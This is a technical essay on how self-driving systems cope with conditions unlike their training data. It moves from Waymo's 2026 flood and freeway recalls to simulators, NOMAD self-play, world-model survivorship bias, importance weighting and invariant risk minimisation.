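Floods tested Waymo's weather limits before snow did. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that one of the company's cars became stranded in the city in April 2026, two months after the service began there. On 20 April a second car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car but did not stop it. The water swept the car into Salado Creek. Both cars were empty, and nobody was hurt.

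Waymo described the software's behaviour in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a type of report that manufacturers must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, when they recall a product. Waymo defined the defect as a tendency, on faster roads, to slow but not stop after detecting a lane that might be impassable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of its system.

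Waymo owns the whole fleet and could change the cars' instructions remotely, so no car had to visit a garage. On the day of the accident, it used weather rules and map changes to bar the cars from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This interim remedy restricted where the cars could go but did not fix their faulty response to water. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and NHTSA required an amended report describing that remedy.

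The interim limits were in force on 20 May, when more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. Claims Journal (2026) reported that an empty car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo said the car met a flooded road "and stopped" (Quartz, 2026), which leaves unclear whether it stopped before or after entering the water. Rachel Knudsen, a passenger, said her car got past one pool and then slowed less than she expected before hitting another (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo later said that one car had needed recovery and a handful of others had been delayed.

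Timing was part of the problem. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory. Waymo also monitors the weather using other inputs, but evidently those didn't lead it to take its cars off the roads in time either.

Waymo closed its Atlanta service for about a week. On 22 May it also paused service in Austin, Dallas and Houston because severe weather was forecast. San Antonio had been without rides since late April. Service there resumed in September, after updates that included the ability to detect floodwater, and opened to all riders on 14 October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026).

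Heavy rain then reached San Francisco on 18 November. One Waymo car blocked a flooded intersection near the Panhandle and another sat disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Waymo suspended the Bay Area service around 11 that morning. It paused the service again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of forecast storms and the year's highest tides.

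### What failed at the flooded road

A self-driving car may enter a flood because its sensors and software miss the water, because the software detects the water but chooses the wrong action, or because the operator allowed the car onto a road that should have been off limits to it. In San Antonio the software did detect the water, so the fault lay at least partly in the decision that followed. Waymo had also not excluded the road from the car's working limits.

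A system can perceive a hazard and still drive into it. Suppose the software estimates a 10% chance that the water ahead is too deep. It assigns a penalty of 100 to driving into deep water and none to driving through shallow water, so the expected penalty for going on is 10. If the penalty for stopping is 5, the car stops. If it is 20, perhaps because a car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind, the car goes on, even though the estimated chance of deep water is the same. This might explain why Waymo's defect was confined to faster roads, but the company has not said so.

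Missing training data is another possible cause. A network trained on many puddles and few deep floods could easily underestimate the depth, since muddy water looks much the same from above at ten centimetres and at sixty. But Waymo's report doesn't mention training data, and its field for the cause is blank. A poor depth estimate, a badly chosen penalty, or a simple rule to slow down for standing water would each produce the same result. The accident is evidence that Waymo had not prepared its system adequately for floods, but not that more recordings of floods would have prevented it.

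Two other Waymo recalls describe faulty decisions more explicitly. The first followed repeated cases of cars driving into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed these to the cars giving other hazards too much priority, failing to recognise the zone, or both. The second concerned a collision in May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the car obeyed an officer's signal to stop, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and then moved into the path of another vehicle.

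Unlike the car in San Antonio, which entered a creek, the San Francisco cars stopped at or in the water and blocked traffic. That is much safer but can still delay an ambulance. If Waymo's updates had made the software more likely to stop, some increase in such obstruction was to be expected. To avoid both mistakes, a car has to judge the water's depth well or stay away from the water.

### Whether the limits worked or came too late

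A defender of Waymo can argue that the limits worked as intended. The company changed the rules for its entire fleet on the day of the San Antonio accident, which no authority could do with 3,791 human drivers. In May it suspended service in three Texas cities because of a forecast, and on 23 November it withdrew its cars from the Bay Area before the storm. These pauses cost it fares and inconvenienced its customers, and a company that treats such losses as normal is doing what the method requires.

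A critic can answer that Waymo kept discovering where the limit should have been only after its cars had passed it. The San Antonio pause came after two cars had entered floods, and the pauses in Atlanta and in San Francisco on 18 November came after cars were already in trouble. The April restrictions were meant to keep cars away from floods on faster roads, but a month later the fleet was still driving in Atlanta as the streets flooded. On this view, a pause that follows a stranded car is an emergency response and shouldn't count as evidence that the domain works.

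Both are right about some of the storms. When a forecast gave Waymo several hours, it kept its cars out of the way. In Atlanta, its limits were weak against a storm that arrived ahead of the official warnings. That excuse is less convincing for San Francisco, because atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air behind the storm there, usually appear in forecasts well in advance. Waymo did act earlier five days later, but by then city officials had asked residents to avoid travel, which made the decision easier.

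The number of stranded cars is not enough to judge how well the limits were placed, because a company could avoid every flood by suspending service whenever it rained. One would also need to know how many storms the fleet drove through without difficulty and how many closures were unnecessary.

### Freeways as a limit by road type

Road type is a harder limit to keep than it looks, because the construction zones on freeways move. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that before November 2026 Waymo allowed its cars on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas. In April six cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated its software, and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

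The update didn't solve the problem. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an imminent hazard to public safety. The department cited two incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too and filed another recall while it was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

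Stating the service's limits worked in one respect, because the DMV could remove freeways and leave the service on city streets running. But Waymo had to give up the whole freeway network, although construction zones occupy only a small part of it at any time, because its cars could recognise a freeway but couldn't reliably recognise a closed lane.

### The cost, and the need for warning

Every limit loses the operator some business. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) points out that without freeways, many trips take longer and may cost more. Local preparation is also slow. Waymo plans to add 20 more cities, and preparing them one at a time would take nearly 17 years if each took ten months, as Denver did. It therefore has to prepare many cities at once, with cars, staff and maps in each. A developer whose software could drive anywhere would avoid much of that expense,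 so Wayve's approach appeals even to people who doubt its evidence.

Weather limits also involve a choice between unnecessary closures and late ones. Suppose storms threaten a city on 40 days a year and flood its streets on four of them. An operator that closes on every threat avoids all four floods but shuts the service on 36 days without one. If it waits for official flood warnings, and one flood in four arrives before its warning, it loses very few days but has cars in a flood once a year. Better forecasts could reduce both problems, but without them the operator can reduce one only by increasing the other.

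Some floods, such as those from burst water mains, come without a forecast. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how a car would respond to a burst main, and the company did not answer. The car would have to detect the flood with its own sensors, with little time to respond. At 40 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road needs about 49 m to stop. At 65 mph it needs about 120 m. The software has to recognise at that distance that the water is, or might be, too deep, and respond even when the depth is uncertain. Statistical methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs may help with the recognition, but the San Antonio car had already detected the water.

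The warning must also come early enough for the fallback to work. A car can pull over safely only if it has somewhere dry to stop. According to the Atlanta newspaper, Knudsen said her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over and turned into a flooded church car park.

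## The view that a simulator can supply the missing conditions

A developer can also generate the target conditions instead of waiting for cars to record them. Suppose a dangerous scene, such as a child running out from behind a van, comes up once in 10,000 hours of driving. Sixty cars each driving ten hours a day would encounter it about every 17 days, so recording a thousand examples would take about 45 years. A simulator can start every run a few seconds before the child appears, skipping the ordinary driving in between.

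Simulated scenes also come with correct labels, because the program sets each car's position. A developer can run one scene twice and change only the rain, which is impossible on a real road. And since a simulated crash hurts nobody, developers can let a driving model make mistakes and train it on the consequences.

A model trained in a simulator and used in a real city still faces a distribution shift. The difference between its performance in the simulator and in the city is called the sim-to-real gap. Simulation is worthwhile if this gap is smaller than the loss in performance when a model trained in another real city is used in the new one.

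### Four kinds of simulator

In a hand-built simulator, artists model the streets and programmers write the rules for weather, traffic and pedestrians. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes one such simulator, CARLA, as the de facto standard for closed-loop research in universities. A simulator's designers can add any condition they know how to describe, but a model will exploit whatever they get wrong. CARLA's first public leaderboard had no penalty for driving slowly, and a car could ignore stop signs. Cars moved so slowly that pedestrians hardly mattered. The second version of the leaderboard enforces higher speeds and includes more complex situations.

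A replay simulator starts from a real drive. In the simplest version, the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, describe more elaborate versions, in which the other cars react and the simulator works out what the sensors would have recorded from a new position. One way to do this is 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a huge number of small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs. A program fits the blobs to the recorded images and then draws them from wherever the car has moved to. The pictures look real, but only for streets that somebody has already driven along. (Some simulators mix the two approaches. *DriveE2E* takes traffic that roadside sensors recorded at real junctions and puts it into digital copies of those junctions inside CARLA.)

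A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, given the current scene and the car's planned movement. Some, such as Wayve's GAIA, produce images, while others predict only a compressed description of the scene. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, explain that a driving model can practise on these descriptions without the computation needed to produce images. To simulate several seconds, the network must use each prediction as input for the next, so its errors build up like those of a car drifting out of its lane.

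The last kind is a synthetic dataset, a fixed set of recordings from a simulator. It can't react to a model's actions, but its makers control the conditions exactly. In *SHIFT* (2022), Sun, Segu and colleagues used CARLA to produce more than 70 hours of driving with varying cloud, rain, fog, daylight and traffic. They trained models on clear daytime scenes and tested them in other conditions.

| Test condition | Labelling every pixel (average overlap with the true regions, %) | Detecting objects (average precision, %) |
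|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 83.6 | 46.9 |
| Overcast | 79.4 | 41.1 |
| Rain | 54.6 | 41.3 |
| Fog | 62.4 | 21.0 |
| Night | 42.8 | 15.4 |

In simulation, the model that labels pixels did worse in rain than in fog, while the object detector did far worse in fog. This would be hard to discover from real recordings, because foggy and rainy drives also differ in traffic and location. Sun and colleagues found a similar trend across weather conditions in BDD100K, a large collection of real driving images. This is good evidence that simulated weather can show which conditions are difficult, though a model's score in simulated fog may still differ greatly from its score in real fog.

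### Domain randomisation

A developer often doesn't know what the target conditions will be. Domain randomisation handles this by varying the uncertain features in the simulator so widely that the real conditions become one more variation.

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 m to stop if the coefficient of friction between tyres and road is 0.7, about 20 m if it is 0.5, and about 33 m if it is 0.3. A policy (the rule that turns what a car observes into an action) trained only at 0.7 will start to brake 14 m before the stop line, so on a road with a coefficient of 0.5 it will overshoot by about 6 m. If the simulator instead draws a new value between 0.3 and 0.9 for every run, the policy will have trained on roads close to the real one, even though nobody knew the real value. It can learn to start braking 33 m before the line every time or, if it can observe how the car responds, to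 brake lightly early on to estimate the grip.

Developers can randomise appearance in the same way, by changing the light, colours and textures from run to run. They hope for much the same result as Wayve, but they create the variety themselves.

The range has to include the target, but a wide range makes the policy perform worse in some conditions. A policy that always brakes 33 m early will be slow and irritating on a dry road. Randomisation also works only on features the simulator has a setting for. Varying the amount of rain won't prepare a car for a flood if water never collects on the simulated road. There is also little reason to randomise a fact about the target that is already known. A car going to Singapore doesn't have to be ready for every possible street layout, because the city's streets are already mapped.

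### How NOMAD uses the map of a new city

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, built a method around that last point. They call it NOMAD (from "no data map-based self-play for autonomous driving"), and they tested it mainly on the move from Boston to Singapore, with recordings from the nuPlan dataset. It has five parts:

1. A network learns to copy human drivers in 3,200 recorded Boston scenarios. It receives no images. Its input is a list of facts, such as the car's speed and goal and the positions of nearby vehicles, lanes and road edges. Ten times a second, it chooses how far to move forwards and sideways and how much to turn.
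2. A program takes 3,200 sections of the Singapore map and creates eight traffic scenes for each, or 25,600 in all. It places cars in the lanes at roughly the city's traffic density, gives them speeds that are mostly somewhat below the limit, and sets each moving car a goal further along the road.
3. The policy then practises by self-play, which means that every car in a scene runs the same policy. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it. Training lasts for a billion steps and takes 72 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, or less time on several.
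4. Each car receives a reward of 1.0 for reaching its goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road.
5. A penalty discourages the policy from departing too far from the copy of the Boston drivers.

The reward has no term for keeping left. But the cars start in the correct lanes for Singapore and their goals lie further along those lanes, so a car that drifts to the right risks a head-on collision. The map therefore provides most of what the cars would have learned from human demonstrations.

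The penalty is needed because the reward is so simple. A car could collect the full 1.0 while swerving and braking in ways that no person would. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

divergence = sum over actions of (old probability) × ln(old probability / new probability)

Suppose the Boston policy slows gently with probability 0.9 and brakes hard with probability 0.1. If the new policy does each half the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37. If it reverses the two probabilities, the divergence is 1.76. The divergence grows without limit as the new policy stops taking an action that Boston drivers often took, but rises only slightly when the new policy adds a rare new action. Wang and colleagues average the divergence over each scene, multiply it by 0.08 and subtract it from the quantity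 the training maximises. A larger multiplier kept the driving more human but left more cars short of their goals.

### What the policy achieved in Singapore

Wang and colleagues tested the result on 800 nine-second scenarios recorded in Singapore, which they had kept out of training. A run succeeds if the car comes within 2 m of its goal. The realism score ranges from 0 to 1 and compares the simulated cars with human drivers on features such as speed, acceleration, and distance from other vehicles and the edge of the road.

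| Policy tested in Singapore | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Boston drivers | 42% | 0.680 |
| Copy of Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.701 |
| Self-play on the Singapore map, with no human data | about 99% | 0.65–0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded human drives, rounded to the policy's set of actions | 88% | 0.806 |

NOMAD has a range of results because Wang and colleagues saved the policy at many points during training. The later versions reached more goals but drove slightly less like people. A typical version had a success rate above 90% and a realism of about 0.765. The human drives have a success rate below 100% only because the rounding makes some of them miss the goal, so NOMAD's higher success rates don't mean that it drives better than people.

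Most of the improvement came from cars staying on the road. Failures in which the car left the road fell from 36.0% of runs with the Boston copy to 0.9% with NOMAD. Failures involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%, and failures from running out of time alone fell from 20.5% to 6.5%.

To see whether the local map mattered, Wang and colleagues gave the Boston copy the same self-play training in Boston and then tested it in Singapore. It did better than the plain copy, but its success rate levelled off far below NOMAD's and its realism barely rose. Without the human starting point, the policy reached nearly every goal but drove much less like a person, as the third row of the table shows.

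Only part of the rise from 42% to over 90% came from adapting to the new city. The Boston copy succeeded in only 56% of scenarios in Boston, so its success rate fell by about 14 points in Singapore, and NOMAD then raised it by around 50. Much of that gain must come from better driving in general. But practice in Boston should also have improved the driving in general, and it wasn't enough, so the Singapore map did make a real contribution.

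The side of the road explains little of the Boston copy's difficulty in Singapore. When Wang and colleagues flipped the Singapore map so that traffic kept right, the copy's success rate rose only from 42% to 44%. NOMAD's gains were similar between Boston and Pittsburgh, where traffic already keeps right.

A well-known weakness of self-play is that the cars may develop habits that only work among themselves. Wang and colleagues trained five policies separately and mixed them in the same traffic, and the policies did as well together as they had apart. In a harder test, the other cars followed the recorded paths of human drivers and did not react. The success rate fell, but NOMAD still beat the Boston copy by a wide margin.

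### What NOMAD leaves out

Nine seconds is long enough for one junction, but too short to show how small errors add up over a journey. The policy is given the exact positions of nearby vehicles, so the experiment doesn't test whether a car's cameras would detect them. The simulator doesn't model weather, tyres, brakes or steering, and the cars move exactly as the policy commands. The generated training scenes contain only vehicles.

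NOMAD needs no demonstrations from Singapore for training, but Wang and colleagues did use Singapore recordings to estimate the traffic density. Their map also had no speed limits, so they used the highest starting speed recorded in each section instead. A company could get the density and speed limits from other sources, and a moderate error in the density made little difference, although a large one did. Wang and colleagues also needed human recordings to score realism. Without any, a developer could measure whether the cars reached their goals but not whether they drove like local people.

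All the Singapore recordings come from one district, and the test scenarios use the same roads as the training maps. This is a fair test for a company that already has a map of the area, but it measures how well the policy handles new traffic on familiar roads and gives less information about the rest of the city. Wang and colleagues present NOMAD as a way to adapt a policy with few resources and do not claim that the result is ready for real roads.

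One of NOMAD's remaining failures is especially relevant to simulation in general. It was too cautious around rows of cars parked at the kerb and often ran out of time. The map didn't mark parking zones, so the program could not put parked cars in realistic places, and the policy got little training with them.

### Errors of appearance

The parked cars are a minor example of the main objection to simulation, that a simulator contains only what its makers and their data put into it. Generating more scenes won't add anything missing from the source data. How serious the gap is depends on whether it concerns how things look, how vehicles move or how other people behave.

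Simulators have improved the most in appearance. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a test that gave three driving models real nuScenes images and images of the same scenes rebuilt with Gaussian splatting. The models' path errors were very close on the two sets. But the test was open-loop, so the simulator only had to draw each scene from places where the real car had been. When a model steers the simulated car, the car will go elsewhere, where the rebuilt scene is less reliable.

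To turn an accurate reconstruction of a dry street in Boston into a wet street in Singapore, someone must add the rain and the reflections, so the simulator depends on its makers' understanding of rain. Randomising the lighting and textures can compensate for some of their mistakes.

### Errors of physics

The objection is weaker for physics, because a simulator doesn't have to learn physics from recordings of traffic. The same equations of motion hold in every city, and engineers can weigh a car, measure its brakes and drive it on ice at a test track, as Waymo does.

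But simple equations often fail in the conditions developers most want to simulate. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a common model that treats the car as a bicycle and ignores sliding tyres. The model suits path planning as long as the sideways acceleration stays below half the limit that friction allows. On dry asphalt with a coefficient of friction of 0.9, that is about 4.4 m/s², so at 36 km/h the model works for any bend with a radius above 23 m. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the radius has to be more than 200 m at the same speed. Nearly every city corner is tighter than that, so a simulator that changed the friction but kept the bicycle model would be wrong at almost every icy turn.

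The car itself can also change, since it may carry more passengers or a company may install the software in another vehicle. Li and colleagues point out that many world models learn the movement of the car and the movement of its surroundings together from the same images, so a heavier car spoils the whole prediction. They split the model into one part that predicts how the car responds to its controls and another that predicts how the surroundings change once the car has moved. A developer can then replace the first part for a new vehicle and keep the second. Their method handled altered vehicles better than earlier ones did, but they tested it only in simulation, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on a real truck.

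### Errors in how other people behave

The behaviour of other road users is harder to simulate, because no equation describes it and it varies from city to city. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) warns that flaws in a learned traffic simulator can reward a policy for not stopping at intersections. For example, if the simulated drivers often fail to brake for a stopped car, a policy trained to avoid collisions will learn not to stop there. The paper proposes extra training in which the simulator controls only some of the road users, as it must when a separate policy is driving one of the cars.

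Self-play replaces local drivers with copies of the policy, so there is no need to record them. But the copies will behave like local drivers only if the map or the reward leads them to. Wang and colleagues accept that a map can't capture local driving culture. For example, if drivers in a city usually flash their lights to give way, self-play on a map of that city won't produce the signal.

A learned world model can pick up such habits from recordings, but it will also reproduce the recordings' gaps. Most driving recordings end safely, because crashes are rare and the people who collect data drive carefully. Even dangerous scenes usually end with somebody braking in time. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison call this survivorship bias and tested its effects in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026).

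They took 100 dash-cam videos that end in a collision and gave two existing world models, Vista and GEM, a single frame from half a second before the impact, along with the path the car actually took. They then checked by eye whether the video each model generated contained a collision. Vista produced one in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In one scene, a van crossed the car's path and hit it, but in Vista's version the van vanished, and in GEM's the car stopped, although GEM had been instructed to keep it moving. In other generated videos, the vehicle ahead pulled away just in time or the gap between the two vehicles stopped closing.

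This is strong evidence for the objection. Half a second before a crash there is very little left to predict, so ordinary uncertainty can't explain the result. A driving model that used Vista to compare braking with carrying on would often rate both as safe.

### Filling the gaps from other sources

As a remedy, the Wisconsin group also trained a new model on about equal amounts of routine driving from nuScenes and real accident videos from the MM-AU collection. During training, they gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users, so that a small pedestrian would count for more than a large area of sky. The new model produced a collision in 86 of the 100 scenes.

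That comparison favours the new model somewhat, because it had trained on other videos from the same collection as the test and might have learned that this type of footage ends in a crash. To check, the researchers gave it 50 uneventful clips from the collection. It produced a false collision in 8% of them, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On 100 clips from nuScenes, no model produced false collisions in more than 1%. The new model was therefore responding mainly to the danger in the scene.

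Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high for constant use. If one scene in 10,000 were about to end in a crash, the model would predict about 100 false collisions for every real one. The harm depends largely on whether these false alarms make the car brake. The researchers have the model generate a future for each path the car could take and then choose the path with the best outcome, so a false collision does no harm if it appears in every option.

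The trial used a real van and a dummy on a wheeled cart. A human drove, and at recorded moments the two world models chose only whether to carry on or brake. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model chose to brake every time and Vista 30% of the time. Before the crossing, Vista correctly chose to carry on every time and the new model did so 90% of the time. All three of the new model's mistakes came at the last moment before the dummy moved. The new model had no training data from the van, so the ability did carry over to a new vehicle, but the trial had six slow runs past one type of hazard.

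*ReSim* (2025) pursues the same goal more cheaply by combining real recordings of good driving with bad driving from a simulator, where cars can safely leave the road or hit each other. The world model learns what streets look like from the real recordings and what happens when someone drives badly from the simulated ones.

Both remedies answer the objection only in part. A simulator can cover conditions missing from the source city if its makers add information from elsewhere, such as a map of the target city, measurements of ice or videos of other people's accidents. But someone has to know what is missing and find a source for it. NOMAD's makers knew that Singapore had different roads, and the Wisconsin group knew that their data lacked crashes. Simulation helps less with conditions that nobody has thought of.

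### How well simulated results predict real ones

Developers also use simulators to estimate how well a finished system will drive. The most direct way to check these estimates is to compare simulated and real results for the same scenes. Luo and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker NVIDIA, did this for 138 real drives through intersections and 75 on curvy roads. They rebuilt each scene in a simulator from its recording and ran the same driving policy in it. The correlation between real and simulated values was above 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the centre of the lane.

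A high correlation doesn't mean that the simulator gives the right value. If it always added 2 m to the distance, the correlation would still be perfect. Luo and colleagues therefore use the paired runs to correct the simulator:

estimate = average of (real − β × simulated) over the paired runs + β × average of the extra simulated runs

β depends on how strongly the real and simulated results are correlated. Suppose β is 1, the real drives have an average closest distance of 10 m, and simulations of the same drives give 11 m. If many more simulated drives average 12 m, the estimate is (10 − 11) + 12 = 11 m, and the simulator's constant error cancels out.

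The number of real tests that a simulator saves varies widely. With 138 real intersection drives and 781 extra simulated ones, Luo and colleagues estimated the average closest distance as precisely as they would have with 807 real drives alone. They also tested a four-legged robot that had learned to walk in a simulator, measuring how well it followed commands to move at a given speed. The correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07, so the simulator saved no real tests. A network trained to predict real results from simulated ones raised the correlation to 0.62 and cut the number of real tests needed from 200 to 145.

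One likely reason for the contrast is that the driving simulator started from a recording of the same street, traffic and moment, so it had to generate little new detail. A correlation of 0.9 on rebuilt drives is therefore good evidence about conditions similar to those in the recordings, but weak evidence about a simulated blizzard that no car has driven through.

Luo and colleagues also estimate only averages, and say that rare and extreme results need separate work. Two systems can both keep an average distance of 10 m from other vehicles even if one hits a cyclist once a month. The theory assumes that the real and simulated scenes are both fair samples of the conditions of use. If the real drives come from Boston, the correction they provide may be wrong for Singapore. A developer therefore still has to do some real driving in a new city before trusting a simulator of it.

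## The view that a shift can be detected and corrected in use

A simulator helps only with conditions that someone thought to include. Another approach is to accept that the target will differ from the source and prepare the model for the difference. Developers can reweight the training examples, build the model on relations that stay the same everywhere, flag unfamiliar inputs, or adapt the model to the target. These methods address different kinds of shift, so one that works well for a change in the weather may be useless for a change in the traffic rules.

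### Importance weighting

Importance weighting corrects for covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Hidetoshi Shimodaira set out the method in 2000, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes the versions that followed. Each training example x receives the weight

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

and training then minimises the weighted average of the errors.

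Suppose a survey covers 800 young people and 200 old people, but the target population is half young and half old. Each young respondent gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each old respondent a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, so each group counts as 500 people. If 30% of the young and 60% of the old respondents support a new tram line, the unweighted figure is 36% and the weighted figure is 45%. The weighted figure is the better estimate for the target population, provided that support within each age group is the same in both populations.

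The correction makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now rests on 200 people. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size in the example is 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 1,000,000 / 1,562.5 = 640, so the weighted survey is roughly as precise as a survey of 640 people drawn at random from the target. *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) explains the formula by its two extremes, in which equal weights give the full sample size and putting all the weight on one example gives 1.

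The loss compounds with each additional way the populations differ. If ten independent characteristics each shifted from 80/20 to 50/50, the effective sample size would fall to 1,000 × 0.64¹⁰, or about 12 people. In the experiments in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020), weighting could fail with many features even when the researchers knew the true weights. They therefore attributed the problem more to small effective samples than to errors in estimating the weights, and found that using fewer features helped. Astronomers had the same problem when they trained a classifier on 4,614 identified gamma-ray sources to classify unidentified ones. According to *Effect of covariate shift on multi-class classification of Fermi-LAT sources* (2023), weighting reduced the effective number to 961, even with each weight capped at 10.

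Shimodaira also proposed a compromise, which raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the weights in the survey become 0.79 and 1.58 and the effective sample size rises to 900, which makes the estimate more stable. But old people then count for only a third of the weighted sample, so the estimate is 40%, which is further from the right answer.

Developers can't calculate the probability of a camera image, so they estimate the weights with a classifier. They train it on equal numbers of source and target images to give the probability s that an image came from the source. The image's weight is (1 − s) / s, so an image with s = 0.2 gets a weight of 4. This method requires target images but not the correct outputs for them.

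Weights change a trained model only if it has to compromise between examples. In the survey, weighting moves a model that gives one figure for everybody from 36% to 45%, but a model with separate figures for young and old gives 30% and 60% whatever the weights. A large neural network is often closer to the second model, so weighting may be more useful for testing it than for training it. In the earlier weather example, a developer could weight each rainy night by 8 and each dry day by 0.63 to obtain the wetter place's 5.2% error from the original test. If that test had 1,000 scenes, its effective size after weighting would be 279.

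Weighting fails completely if the source has no old people, since calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. This failure does not show up in the effective sample size, because 1,000 young people with equal weights still count as 1,000.

Weighting also fails if the relation between age and support is different in the target population. If only 40% of old people there support the tram line, true support is 35%. The weighted estimate is still 45%, which is further from the truth than the unweighted 36%.

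### Relations that hold in every source

A developer can try to build the model only on relations between inputs and outputs that stay the same from place to place. The argument for this, which comes from the study of causes, is that a clue with the same link to the outcome in several sources is more likely to come from a stable mechanism, and so more likely to work in a new place. In the earlier example, brake lights predict a stop in every city because pressing the pedal both lights the lamps and slows the car, while yellow kerb paint depends on a local rule.

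Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, turns this argument into a training rule. It divides the model into a part that extracts features from the input and a classifier, shared across all sources, that produces an output from those features. Training minimises the total error on the condition that, in every source, no other classifier using the same features does better than the shared one.

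Suppose again that a model can use only one of these clues, and that paint correctly predicts a stop 99% of the time in one city and 93% in another, while brake lights are right 90% of the time in both. Ordinary training on the combined data produces a model that uses the paint, which is right 96% of the time on average. But the best probability to assign to the paint's prediction is 0.99 in the first city and 0.93 in the second, so no single classifier based on paint is best in both. For brake lights the best probability is 0.90 in both cities, so invariant risk minimisation produces a model that uses them, even though it scores worse in the two source cities. That model does better in a third city where the paint is right only half the time.

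Like broad training, the rule can't exclude the paint if the paint is equally reliable in every source city. It also can't supply a relation that changes between places. A car moving from Boston to Singapore needs Singapore's turning rule, which a method that removes everything local can't provide.

The condition is hard to impose exactly. The most common approximation, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty that grows when a small change to the classifier would reduce the error in one of the sources. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) found that IRMv1 does not reliably produce the intended invariance, and that models trained with it may still rely on accidental clues.

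### Why plain training often did as well

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight specialised methods with plain training, which minimises the error over all the sources together. They used seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In every test they hid one domain and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

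Plain training did at least as well as the published methods. On the collection with photographs and sketches, its accuracy averaged 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best earlier result. This plain training used a larger network than most earlier studies and varied the training images with random crops and colour changes, so part of the improvement that others had credited to new methods could be achieved without them.

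A developer also has to choose a method's settings. Without correct outputs from the target, the obvious way is to keep the version of the model that scores highest on held-out source data. In the example above, that means choosing the model that relies on the paint, which scores 96%, over the one that relies on the brake lights, which scores 90%. This defeats the purpose of invariant learning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argued that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings without looking at the target.

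*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) lists later scores for six of the seven collections. Plain training averaged 70.9%, invariant risk minimisation 70.6%, and the best of the standard alternatives 71.8%. On coloured handwritten digits, a test from the paper that introduced invariant risk minimisation, the method scored 52.0% and plain training 51.5%.

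Later work has mostly confirmed the finding. In *ERM++* (2023), plain training with further tuning outperformed all the recent methods on the same benchmark. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) cites theoretical and experimental evidence that invariant risk minimisation transfers poorly. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes much of a decade's reported progress to inconsistent testing, and notes that large losses remain on real shifts, such as those between sets of satellite images or tissue slides.

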